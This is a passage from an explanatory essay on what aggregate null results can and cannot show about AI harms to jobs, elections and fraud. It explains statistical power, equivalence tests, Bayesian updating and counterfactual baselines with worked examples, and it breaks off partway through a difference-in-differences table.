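# What aggregate null results can and cannot show about AI harms

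## What is an aggregate null result, and why is it taken as reassurance?

Researchers often look for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in totals, such as an election result, a country's unemployment rate or the share of people in a trial who complete a task. If they detect no effect of AI on the total, they have an aggregate null result. Three such results recur in debates about how worrying AI is. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Samuel Stockwell told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute's researchers had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated disinformation meaningfully affected election results across 2024. Fairlie and Wu found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) that unemployment among recent US college graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026. In *Measuring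 Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a randomized trial of laboratory work that models the making of a virus, in which 4 of 77 novices with AI chatbots finished the core tasks, against 5 of 76 who had only the internet.

People who find no aggregate effect often present the result as reassuring, usually with a caution. Martha Gimbel, a Yale economist whose team found no broad disruption of the US labor market after ChatGPT's release, advised readers of Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025) to "take a deep breath". The team's summary, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, calls the early findings reassuring but urges vigilance. Stockwell similarly said in National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns* that "we should be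 reassured" by the lack of evidence that AI had changed an election result, but warned against complacency. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes, because traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024.

Others draw policy conclusions. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* cites the 2024 findings to argue against laws driven by fear, which could limit free expression. The same findings can also support such laws. In *'Not the AI election'*, Tuquero (2024) reports that Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher at Purdue University, thinks AI misinformation probably did not decide the presidential race, but also that bans, deepfake detection and public warnings had mattered. If Schiff is right, the alarm helped produce the null result, which is therefore poor evidence that the alarm was unnecessary.

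### The argument behind the reassurance

Behind these statements lies one argument:

1. If AI were causing this harm, the total would have moved.
2. The total has not moved.
3. So the harm is absent, or too small to matter.

The logic is sound, so anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion. If rain wets the street and the street is dry, then no rain fell. But the inference fails when the street has a roof over it, however carefully someone inspects the pavement. In the AI debates, researchers put most of their work into measuring the total. Whether a harm would have changed the total is a separate question, and the answer depends on how large the harm is, whom it affects, how soon it arrives and how small a change the study could detect. Better measurement of the total helps only with the last of these.

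Gimbel's team reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations at greatest risk. They found that the shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-risk occupations had stayed remarkably steady. The team concede that their method might miss small effects, though it would clearly detect very large ones. Their result is therefore reassuring about mass displacement, but it doesn't rule out smaller losses, such as the loss of many translators' jobs.

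Some reassurance rests on evidence other than the aggregate result. Stockwell gave two reasons for the election finding: misleading AI content was scarce compared with false statements from politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Both reasons concern how the harm would have to occur, so they would be some evidence even if nobody could measure the effect on votes.

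### The basic terms

Consider a household that replaces an old refrigerator and wants to know whether the new one saves money.

| Term | Meaning | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate outcome | A total or average over a whole population | The monthly electricity bill, which adds up every appliance |
| Effect size | How much a cause changes the outcome | The dollars that the new refrigerator takes off the bill |
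| Null result | A finding of no detected effect | The bills before and after look much alike |
| Confidence interval | The range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, by convention at the 95% level | A saving of anywhere from minus $5 to plus $15 a month |
| Counterfactual baseline | An estimate of what would have happened without the cause (here, without AI) | What the old refrigerator would have cost in the same month and the same weather |

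Researchers usually declare a null result when the p-value exceeds 0.05, meaning that if there were no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one more than one time in twenty. The household's interval includes zero, so its result is null. But the interval also includes a saving of $15 a month, which might pay for the refrigerator within a few years, so the bills are not evidence that the purchase was pointless. If the new refrigerator arrived just before a heat wave, a flat bill could even reflect a large saving, because the bill would have risen with the old one.

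### Four claims behind "no evidence"

"There is no evidence that AI did this" can mean four claims of very different strength. The weakest is that nobody looked, or that nobody could. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) advised readers who hear that there is no evidence that A causes B to ask first whether there is any information at all. There was little for AI in election campaigns. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) describe an attempt at New York University to build a comprehensive archive of AI use in US political communications, which ended with 71 examples. Google and Meta labeled political advertisements that used AI but left the label out of the data that researchers could download, so assistants had to check each advertisement for a small gray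 line of text. The team call it "impetuous" to declare 2024 the AI election that wasn't, and they also criticize the earlier predictions of catastrophe. In Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Jed Kolko warns of a similar "streetlamp bias" in economics, where early research concentrates on questions for which data exist.

A stronger claim is that researchers looked properly and detected nothing. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young workers who had no degree. They also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped searching or had not yet started. No comparison showed a statistically significant rise in unemployment. This finding applies only to the data and method used, and it can be accurate even if a real effect exists.

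A still stronger claim is that any effect is smaller than a stated bound. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains how to support such a claim with an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data exclude effects that large in either direction. Halsey's invented example compares the heart rates of red deer while walking and while rutting, and treats a difference under 10 beats a minute as too small to matter. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245, which is largely inconclusive. Two further tests, one for each direction, give p-values of 0.003 and 0.01, which justify the conclusion that any difference is below 10 beats a minute. In a second version, the data cannot exclude a larger difference in one direction, so more data are needed.

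A confidence interval can be used the same way. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio (the completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it) of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives reason to doubt that the chatbots of mid-2025 tripled novices' chances of finishing, but no reason to doubt that they doubled them.

Even a count of zero puts an upper limit on the true rate. By the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* illustrates with burglaries, zero cases among *n* reports give a 95% interval for the true rate of 0 to 3/*n*. If 1,000 households answer a survey truthfully and none has had a burglary, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000; if 100,000 answer, it could be as high as 3 in 100,000. With enough data, the upper limit can fall below any rate that would matter. Such a result is a precise null, and it is a good reason to be reassured.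 Martin Burton notes in a blog post for Cochrane UK, which promotes reviews of medical research, that large reviews often reach the point where any effect of a treatment is trivially small and further studies are unnecessary.

The strongest claim is that no effect exists. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling the idea that AI reduces jobs "complete nonsense". He argued that AI expands the demand for labor, a theory about the economy that Fairlie and Wu's own null result cannot establish. Halsey explains that a p-value cannot show there is no effect, because its calculation assumes there is none and so cannot measure how likely that assumption is. Researchers can show that their data fit an effect of zero better than some specified alternative, but an effect of exactly zero is rare outside simple counts.

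Writers easily move up this scale, sometimes within a few lines. The headline of *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, reports a failure to detect. The article's opening sentence states that AI disinformation and deepfakes failed to "meaningfully impact" the results, which is a claim about the size of the effect, but it gives no size. Scientists do this too. Halsey cites an estimate that around half of research papers misreport non-significant results as showing no effect. The rate varies by field and by method of counting. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 18 of 63 statements in abstracts made this error, while the other 45 kept some caveat.

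Altman and Bland give a medical case in which the mistake could have led to deaths. A trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins and enrolled 100 patients, although the reported sample-size calculation showed that 1,800 were needed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

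### How the argument fails, and how its critics can fail

A real harm can fail to show up in the total for four reasons. First, the study may have too little statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Hong and colleagues estimated that their study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Second, the baseline may be poor. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that employers may be responding to AI by hiring more slowly. If so, the lost jobs never existed, and measuring the loss requires an estimate of how many there would have been. Third, the harm may fall on a few people or come in rare events, and so barely change the average. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady among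 experienced workers. Fourth, the harm may be delayed. Goldman Sachs takes this view of the missing wave of AI layoffs, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

These objections need different remedies. A larger sample raises power and does nothing about delay.

These objections are also dangerously easy to use. Someone determined to believe in a harm can meet any null result with one of them, then switch to another if the next study is larger. They could take a rise in unemployment as confirmation of the harm and a flat rate as a sign that it was hidden, so no observation could count against their claim. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* describes a practical problem as well, in research on short counseling sessions for drinkers. If researchers treat every null result as mere absence of evidence, they may spend years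 and money searching for an effect that does not exist.

An inconclusive study can still contain useful evidence. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five reached statistical significance, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. It was wrong to read the other 19 as evidence that the drugs failed, and it would have been wrong to discard them, because they provided part of the information that settled the question.

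A null result counts most against a specific prediction. Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. He hedged the forecast, but he specified a group, a date and an overall rate. Fairlie and Wu examined that group that summer and found no spike in unemployment. Someone who still expects the harm, but later or among fewer people, can keep the claim testable by saying which workers will be affected, by when, and how large the change will be.

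## How large an effect could a study have missed?

Suppose a bank gives an AI assistant to 1,000 randomly chosen customers and withholds it from another 1,000. To test whether fraudsters will learn to exploit the assistant, researchers count how many customers in each group lose money to fraud over a year. Without the assistant, 5% do. If the assistant raises the rate to 7%, it creates 20,000 extra victims for every million users. But this study would have only about a 47% chance of detecting that increase. If it missed the increase, the result would be null, and the bank could truthfully announce that researchers had found no significant increase in fraud.

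### What determines statistical power

The 47% is the study's statistical power to detect a rise of 2 percentage points. It depends partly on how much the two groups would differ by chance. Even if the assistant were harmless, the groups would rarely have exactly the same number of victims. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For a yes/no outcome such as fraud, it depends only on the rate and the number of people, because the rate *p* determines the variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*), as a post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog explains.

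With true rates of 5% and 7%, the standard error in the bank's study is about 1.06 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 2.1 points here. The true rise of 2 points is just below that threshold. Because the observed difference varies by chance, it will exceed the threshold in slightly fewer than half of such studies.

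EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, gives a common formula for this calculation. With a 5% threshold it becomes:

power = Φ( *d*√*N* / 2σ − 1.96 )

Here *d* is the true difference between the groups, *N* is the total number of people in both groups, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. For the bank, *d* is 0.02, *N* is 2,000 and σ is about 0.24. The expression in brackets is then about −0.08, which gives a power of 47%.

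The study's power depends on the sample size, the size of the harm and the significance threshold. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the bank needs four times as many customers to halve it. To detect a rise in the fraud rate to 7%, the bank would need about 2,200 customers in each group for 80% power and about 3,700 for 95%. The original study has 78% power if the assistant raises the fraud rate to 8%, but only 16% if it raises the rate to 6%. Its power to detect a rise to 7% would be 59% at a 10% threshold and 24% at a 1% threshold, but the 10% threshold would also produce more false alarms.

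Noise reduces a study's power. If the researchers measured customers' savings instead of counting victims, the large differences between rich and poor customers would increase σ. Doubling σ reduces power exactly as much as halving the effect would.

### The minimum detectable effect

Power describes a study's chance of finding one particular effect. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed a simpler way to report it: fix the chance, usually at 80%, and state the smallest true effect that the study would detect that often. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the formula is:

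minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

A true effect of 1.96 standard errors is right at the significance threshold, so a study would detect it only half the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the chance to 80%. At the 5% base rate, the bank's standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 × 2/1,000), or about 0.97 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.7 points. This is slightly too low because the standard error grows as the fraud rate rises, and allowing for that gives about 3.1 points. With either figure, the researchers would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fraud from 5% to 7.5%.

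The term "minimum detectable effect" is a little misleading. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* points out that an estimate about 70% of that size will be statistically significant. If the bank's researchers observed a difference of 2.2 points, they would report a significant increase. When the true effect equals the minimum detectable effect, one study in five will still miss it. J-PAL, a research center that runs trials of anti-poverty programs, more cautiously describes the minimum detectable effect as the size below which researchers may be unable to tell an effect from zero.

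The base rate matters because, when a harm is rare, a small increase in percentage points can be a very large relative increase. If half of all customers normally lost money to fraud, the same 2,000 people would give a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points, which is more points than before but only a 13% increase in the number of victims. If just 0.5% normally lost money, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.9 points, and the number of victims would have to nearly triple to reach it.

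Medical researchers have long run studies that were too small. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials that appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–79 without a significant result. Only 30% of the trials had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness between treatments. A similar sample from 1988 was no better.

### The harmful end of the interval

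After the data are collected, the confidence interval is more informative than the design. Suppose the bank's researchers find 50 victims without the assistant and 58 with it. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.8. The upper end matters most to anyone worried about harm. The data are compatible with 28,000 extra victims per million users, and also with 12,000 fewer. "No significant increase" is an accurate summary of this result, but it omits the possible 28,000 extra victims, which someone deciding whether to offer the assistant to a million people needs to know about.

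An equivalence test turns this reading into a formal claim that the effect is smaller than some limit X. An ordinary test assumes there is no effect unless the data contradict that assumption, whereas an equivalence test assumes an effect at least as large as X until the data contradict it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, describe this as reversing the burden of proof and argue that in public health and regulation, wrongly concluding that there is no difference is often the more serious mistake.

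Altman and Bland raised the same concern in 1995. They gave examples of possible harms that people commonly dismissed for lack of evidence, including a link between cot deaths and antimony in mattresses and the transmission of "mad cow disease" to humans. The lack of evidence had sounded equally reassuring in both cases, but the suspicion about mad cow disease proved right and the one about mattresses did not.

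Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that the procedure's two tests, one for each direction, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −X and X. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. Someone who cares only about harm can test the harmful side alone. Combined with an ordinary significance test, the procedure has four possible outcomes. In the table, the bank has decided in advance that 1 point is the smallest rise that matters.

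| Customers in each group | Victims without and with AI | 95% interval, in points | 90% interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 and 58 | −1.2 to 2.8 | −0.9 to 2.5 | Undetermined |
| 1,000 | 50 and 85 | 1.3 to 5.7 | 1.7 to 5.3 | Harm detected, and large enough to matter |
| 10,000 | 500 and 510 | −0.5 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.6 | Precise null |
| 100,000 | 5,000 and 5,300 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Harm detected, but below the limit |

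The studies in the first and third rows both had null results, and a press release could describe them identically. But only the study with 10,000 customers per group gives good reason to stop worrying about a 1-point rise.

The bank must choose X before it sees the data. Otherwise it could look at the interval in the top row, set X at 2.6 points and announce that the assistant had passed. Choosing X also requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, which statistics cannot supply. According to Lakens, drug regulators often set the limits themselves, for instance by treating differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant. Psychologists have no such rules, so he suggests that where theory and practice give no guidance, they use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This would be a poor rule for AI harms, since a company could get a looser limit by running a smaller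 study. Lakens accepts that a result within limits chosen this way does not show that an effect is too small to matter, and he wants researchers who claim equivalence in an abstract to state their limits there.

Sometimes the person who predicted an effect can supply the limit, meaning the effect size that researchers try to exclude. Lakens describes an experiment with 21 people in each group that found that exposure to organic food made moral judgments harsher. Other researchers repeated it with 184 people. They set their limit at the effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting, or 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. They observed a difference of 0.03 points, and their tests excluded any effect as large as the limit. People who warn of an AI harm can similarly give researchers a limit to test by saying how large they expect the harm to be.

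A confidence interval covers only the error that comes from chance. If half of all victims are too embarrassed to report the fraud, and the assistant raises the true rate from 5% to 7%, the researchers would see a rise from 2.5% to 3.5%. With 10,000 customers in each group, their interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, which excludes the true increase of 2. Lakens sees an asymmetry between showing an effect and showing that one is absent, because outsiders can't easily judge whether an experiment that found nothing was competently run. He recommends independent replication.

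### How far a null result should change a belief

A null result should make anyone less confident that a harm exists, though perhaps only slightly. Bayes' rule gives the amount. It multiplies the odds that someone assigned to the harm before the study by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the harm is real divided by its probability if it is not. When the harm is real, a study produces a null result with a probability of 1 minus its power. When there is no effect, the probability is 1 minus the significance level, usually 95%. So after a null result:

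new odds = old odds × (1 − power) / (1 − significance level)

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the assistant raises fraud to 7% and that it has no effect, so the odds are 1 to 1. The study had a 53% chance of a null result if the assistant raises fraud to 7%, and a 95% chance if it has no effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.53/0.95, or 0.56, so the null result lowers the odds of the increase to 0.56 to 1, a probability of 36%. If the study had 95% power, the ratio would be 0.05/0.95 and the probability would fall to 5%.

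The same null result is therefore stronger evidence against some harms than others. This table applies the formula to the bank's original study of 2,000 customers, starting from even odds in each case.

| Fraud rate with AI, if the harm is real | Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Probability of the harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16% | 0.88 | 47% |
| 7% | 47% | 0.56 | 36% |
| 8% | 78% | 0.23 | 19% |
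| 9% | 94% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

A null result from one modest study makes a doubling of fraud very unlikely, but it is almost no evidence against a one-point rise. The right conclusion also depends on prior beliefs. A critic who was 90% sure of a rise to 7% should still be 83% sure after the null result, and a skeptic who gave it a 10% chance should drop to about 6%. If the study had 95% power to detect that rise, the critic's confidence would fall to 32%.

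The philosopher Elliott Sober worked out the general principle in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). If finding a piece of evidence would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking for it and failing to find it must make the hypothesis less probable. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally. People still use it because the change in probability is often small enough to ignore safely. The size of the change depends on how likely the search was to find the evidence if the hypothesis were true.

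The philosopher Matthew Brewer traces the slogan to an argument among geologists in 1895 about whether glaciers had carried foreign boulders across England. One of them credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued from missing evidence that the sea could not have covered the land, because it would have left traces all over the country. He may have been consistent, because a flood on that scale would have been hard to miss. In the terms used here, his search had high power.

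At the other extreme, a search can be incapable of finding what it is looking for. Sober discusses a fishing net that cannot hold fish shorter than ten inches. A catch of longer fish gives no reason to think that the lake has no small ones. The trial of treatments for bleeding veins that Altman and Bland criticized was nearly as bad. If the difference that its researchers considered worthwhile was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance. A null result was 95% likely whether there was that difference or none at all, so it was no evidence either way.

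In a randomized study, anyone can calculate power from the design. But when the only evidence is that nobody has reported a case, someone has to guess how likely people would have been to report one, and people who guess differently will draw different conclusions from the lack of reports.

Weak null results can add up. If someone starts out thinking a harm is as likely as not to exist, five independent null results from studies with 47% power would lower that probability to about 5%, the same as one null result from a study with 95% power. But this works only if the studies don't share a flaw, such as missing victims who are too embarrassed to report, and if nobody has left a significant result unpublished.

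The formula is limited because it uses only the fact that a result was not significant. Suppose the bank's study finds 50 victims without the assistant and 70 with it. The p-value is 0.06, so this is a null result, but these numbers are about six times as probable if the assistant adds 2 points as if it does nothing. Someone who began 50% confident in the harm should now be about 86% confident, whereas the formula alone would have lowered their confidence to 36%. A null result can be evidence *for* a harm, so the estimate and its interval should always take precedence over whether the result was significant.

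### Power calculated from the result

Researchers who get a null result sometimes try to interpret it by calculating "observed power", the probability that their study would detect an effect if the true effect were the size they observed. Hoenig and Heisey listed articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations after an experiment, and showed that observed power adds nothing to the p-value because it depends entirely on the p-value. For a typical test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and any larger p-value corresponds to a lower power.

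Calculating observed power can also mislead. With 50 and 70 victims, the bank's observed power is 47%, but with 50 and 58 it is only 12%. A researcher who believed that high power makes a null result more convincing would therefore find 20 extra victims more reassuring than 8. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox. The University of Texas' *Common Misteaks*, a guide to statistical errors, adds that the method ignores practical significance, because it doesn't consider which effects would be large enough to matter.

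Power for a hypothetical effect, by contrast, does not depend on the study's results. The bank's study had 47% power to detect a 2-point rise, whatever it went on to find. Hoenig and Heisey nevertheless warn against using even this figure to set an upper limit on the effect once the data are in, and recommend confidence intervals and equivalence tests instead. In the case of 50 and 70 victims, the study had 94% power to detect a 4-point rise and found nothing significant, yet a 4-point rise can't be ruled out because the confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1.

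Others are less strict. *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a commentary on their article, defends the detectable effect size as a decent rough guide to the uncertainty of a null result, but agrees that the confidence interval is a better one. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites a warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues that the case against observed power does not apply to every power analysis researchers run after collecting data.

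If a study gives an interval for the effect, that interval should show how large an effect the study could have missed. But reports often give only the sample size and say that there was no significant effect. Readers who know the base rate can still work out roughly the smallest effect the study could have detected.

### When nothing happens at all

Some studies observe no cases of a harm in either group. The usual standard error is then zero, which would absurdly imply perfect certainty. The rule of three avoids this problem, and its upper limit of 3/*n* takes only a few lines to derive. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that one person escapes the harm is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* independent people all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a lucky run would happen just 5% of the time:

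(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation for samples of more than 30. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom reported zero deaths from the new keyhole operations.

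*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits the best-known example, which comes from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times that of the old one. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the upper limit down to the old agent's rate.

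Winkler and colleagues object that the rule leaves out what doctors already know, such as that a new contrast agent is probably not far more dangerous than the old one. They suppose that doctors initially expect the same average risk as with the old agent and are 95% sure that the risk is below five times that level. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit is then 0.11%, far below the rule's 1.8%. But this lower figure comes mostly from the comparison with the old agent and is only as reliable as that comparison. Someone with no comparable product would have little basis for it.

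They also show that a high upper limit is not always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. When they used the rule of three's upper limit as the false-alarm rate, her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. Their best estimate of the false-alarm rate gave 5.3%. The upper limit made the disorder seem less likely because it assumed that false alarms were more common.

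### How rarely researchers claim a precise null

For decades, researchers have had tools for bounding an effect, but political scientists, at least, seldom report using them. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify 101,475 articles from 156 political science journals, after checking its accuracy against trained human coders. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference, 94% reported an effect in the abstract and 1.7% reported only null results there. In 0.42%, or about 170 articles, the abstract claimed to have excluded effects large enough to matter. The true share could be higher, because some authors may have made that claim only in the body of the article.

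The shortage of null results points to selective publication rather than to political scientists usually guessing right. Briggs and colleagues use an estimate that the average test in the field has 25% power. At that power, about 80% of tests should produce null results even if three-quarters of the effects that researchers look for are real. They estimate that, to explain the gap, significant results must be ten to a hundred times as likely as null results to be published, whether because journals reject null results or because authors never submit them.

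This filter inflates published estimates, so anyone who judges a harm from the literature alone will probably overestimate it. But published null results are often weak evidence. If a study has 25% power, a null result lowers the probability that the harm exists from 50% to only 44%. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they see the data, seems to help somewhat. Among 1,098 preregistered articles, 6.3% of abstracts reported only null results, more than three times the overall share. Still, only 0.64%, about seven articles, claimed to exclude meaningful effects.

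## What is the present being compared with?

The bank in the last section could compare customers who got the assistant with randomly chosen customers who did not. Nobody has withheld AI from a random half of a country, so to say what AI has done to jobs or elections, researchers must estimate the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without AI. Any error in that estimate carries over to the estimated effect, and a confidence interval won't reveal it. If researchers set the baseline a million jobs too low, a loss of a million jobs will look like no effect, however much data they collect.

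Economists usually compare the present with the past, with an earlier trend extended to the present, or with a group that AI has affected less.

### Before and after

The simplest comparison is with the time before AI. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), US employment in finance, information, and professional and business services peaked in April 2023 and had fallen 2% by mid-2026, while employment in all other sectors rose 3.7%. This comparison alone cannot show that AI caused the 2% decline, even though the decline began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

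But much else changed in those years. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, and many companies decided they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Trade policy changed later. *The AI Jobs ‘Bloodbath’ That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, cites a Moody's Analytics study of why monthly job growth across the economy fell from about 175,000 to near zero. Moody's pointed to tariffs, business uncertainty, government budget cuts and limits on immigration.

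The timing fits AI poorly too. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), companies cut back in 2023 after over-hiring, found in 2023 and 2024 that they could manage with fewer people by streamlining their work, and only in 2025 began to save on staff with AI, or to expect that they soon would. If that is right, a before-and-after comparison counts two years of cuts that had other causes as effects of AI. The starting point is also uncertain. That February article put the peak in November 2022, and the June article put it five months later, presumably because of revised data.

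Other shocks can hide a harm as easily as they can look like one. If AI added half a percentage point to the unemployment rate while a strong economy lowered it by the same amount, the rate would stay flat and researchers would report a null result. Election researchers face a similar problem when they compare a result with the final polls, which can be off by several points for reasons unrelated to AI.

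### Extending an old trend

White-collar employment normally grows, so a flat total can be a sign of loss. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, argues that the question is whether employment is as high as it would be without generative AI.

In November 2026 his institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate of this kind in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers extended the 2005–19 growth path of white-collar employment to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. Employment had fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall is jobs that were never added.

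That part depends on the growth rate, and small differences in growth add up over several years. The table shows how the shortfall changes if growth would have differed slightly from the old trend, assuming the projection starts at the end of 2019 and runs for about seven years.

| Assumed growth | Jobs expected in 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points a year faster | 34.0 million | 2.1 million |
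| The 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.1 points a year slower | 33.2 million | 1.3 million |
| 0.25 points a year slower | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
| 0.5 points a year slower | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |

If growth would have been about 0.65 points a year slower without AI, nothing is missing at all.

There is no established growth rate to use for the comparison, and reasonable people base theirs on different years. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* fits a trend to 2015–19, when employment in these sectors grew 1.9% a year, and finds about 3 million jobs missing by early 2026. Axios gives 2.3 million for the same sectors at about the same time, using the hiring patterns of 2010–19. The November report counts 31.9 million jobs in total, fewer than the 34 million Axios counted in June, so its estimate probably differs partly because it covers fewer jobs. But the gap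 of 700,000 between the other two estimates comes almost entirely from the choice of trend.

Levanon defends his choice of years by arguing that growth was steady throughout them, even while the Federal Reserve was raising rates, and so probably reflects the structure of the economy. This is a fair argument, but those five years contained no recession, while 2005–19 contained a very deep one. A forecaster who extended 2003–07 growth in the same way would have been badly wrong by 2010.

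He also rejects the explanation that companies are merely correcting their pandemic over-hiring, because employment in these sectors had only returned to its old trend by late 2022. The information sector, which is closest to the technology companies usually accused of over-hiring, accounts for 246,000 of the missing jobs, compared with 735,000 in finance and about 2 million in professional and business services. The gap has also kept widening, whereas the effects of temporary over-hiring should fade.

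But two of these arguments depend on the 1.9% figure. If normal growth had slowed to 1% a year after 2019, the same employment in late 2022 would have been about 900,000 jobs above trend, which is consistent with over-hiring. The gap in early 2026 would be about 1 million, half of what Levanon says would remain after "a generous haircut". A widening gap isn't conclusive either, because a trend line that is too steep will rise further above actual employment every year, whatever AI does.

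Levanon's point about the sectors still holds. So does the simpler observation that these industries, which have usually shrunk only in recessions, shrank for three years while the economy grew. Office hiring probably did change, but it is much less clear how many jobs are missing, or how many of them are missing because of AI. Levanon accepts that his figures do not prove AI is the only cause, and the November report names interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

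In the most recent data, professional and business services supplied about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the US added in October (Marketplace, *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround*, 2026). In 2010–19, all the white-collar sectors together added about 47,000 a month, so unless the others shrank, the gap narrowed that month. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services also led job openings in October, when the economy-wide openings rate reached its highest level since May 2024. One good month is weak evidence of a recovery, but it is a reason not to assume the gap will keep growing.

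### Comparing two groups

Researchers who use difference-in-differences don't have to guess a growth rate. Their baseline is the change in a group that AI has affected less. The unemployment rates in this example are invented.

| | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 4.0% | 5.5% | +1.5 points |
| Tradespeople | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 point |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +0.5 points |

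Unemployment rose by 1.5 points among office workers and by one point among tradespeople, who have little to fear from chatbots. Researchers assume that office workers' unemployment would also have risen by one point without AI, and attribute the other half-point to AI. The two groups can start with different unemployment rates, but the comparison requires that both rates would have changed by the same amount without AI, and that AI has not harmed the tradespeople.

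Nobody can observe whether either condition holds. The next table splits each group's rise into the part AI caused and the part other things caused. Every row fits the same four unemployment rates, so researchers would estimate an effect of half a point in every case.

| What really happened | Office workers | Tradespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 1.0 from other causes, 0.5 from AI | 1.0 from other causes |
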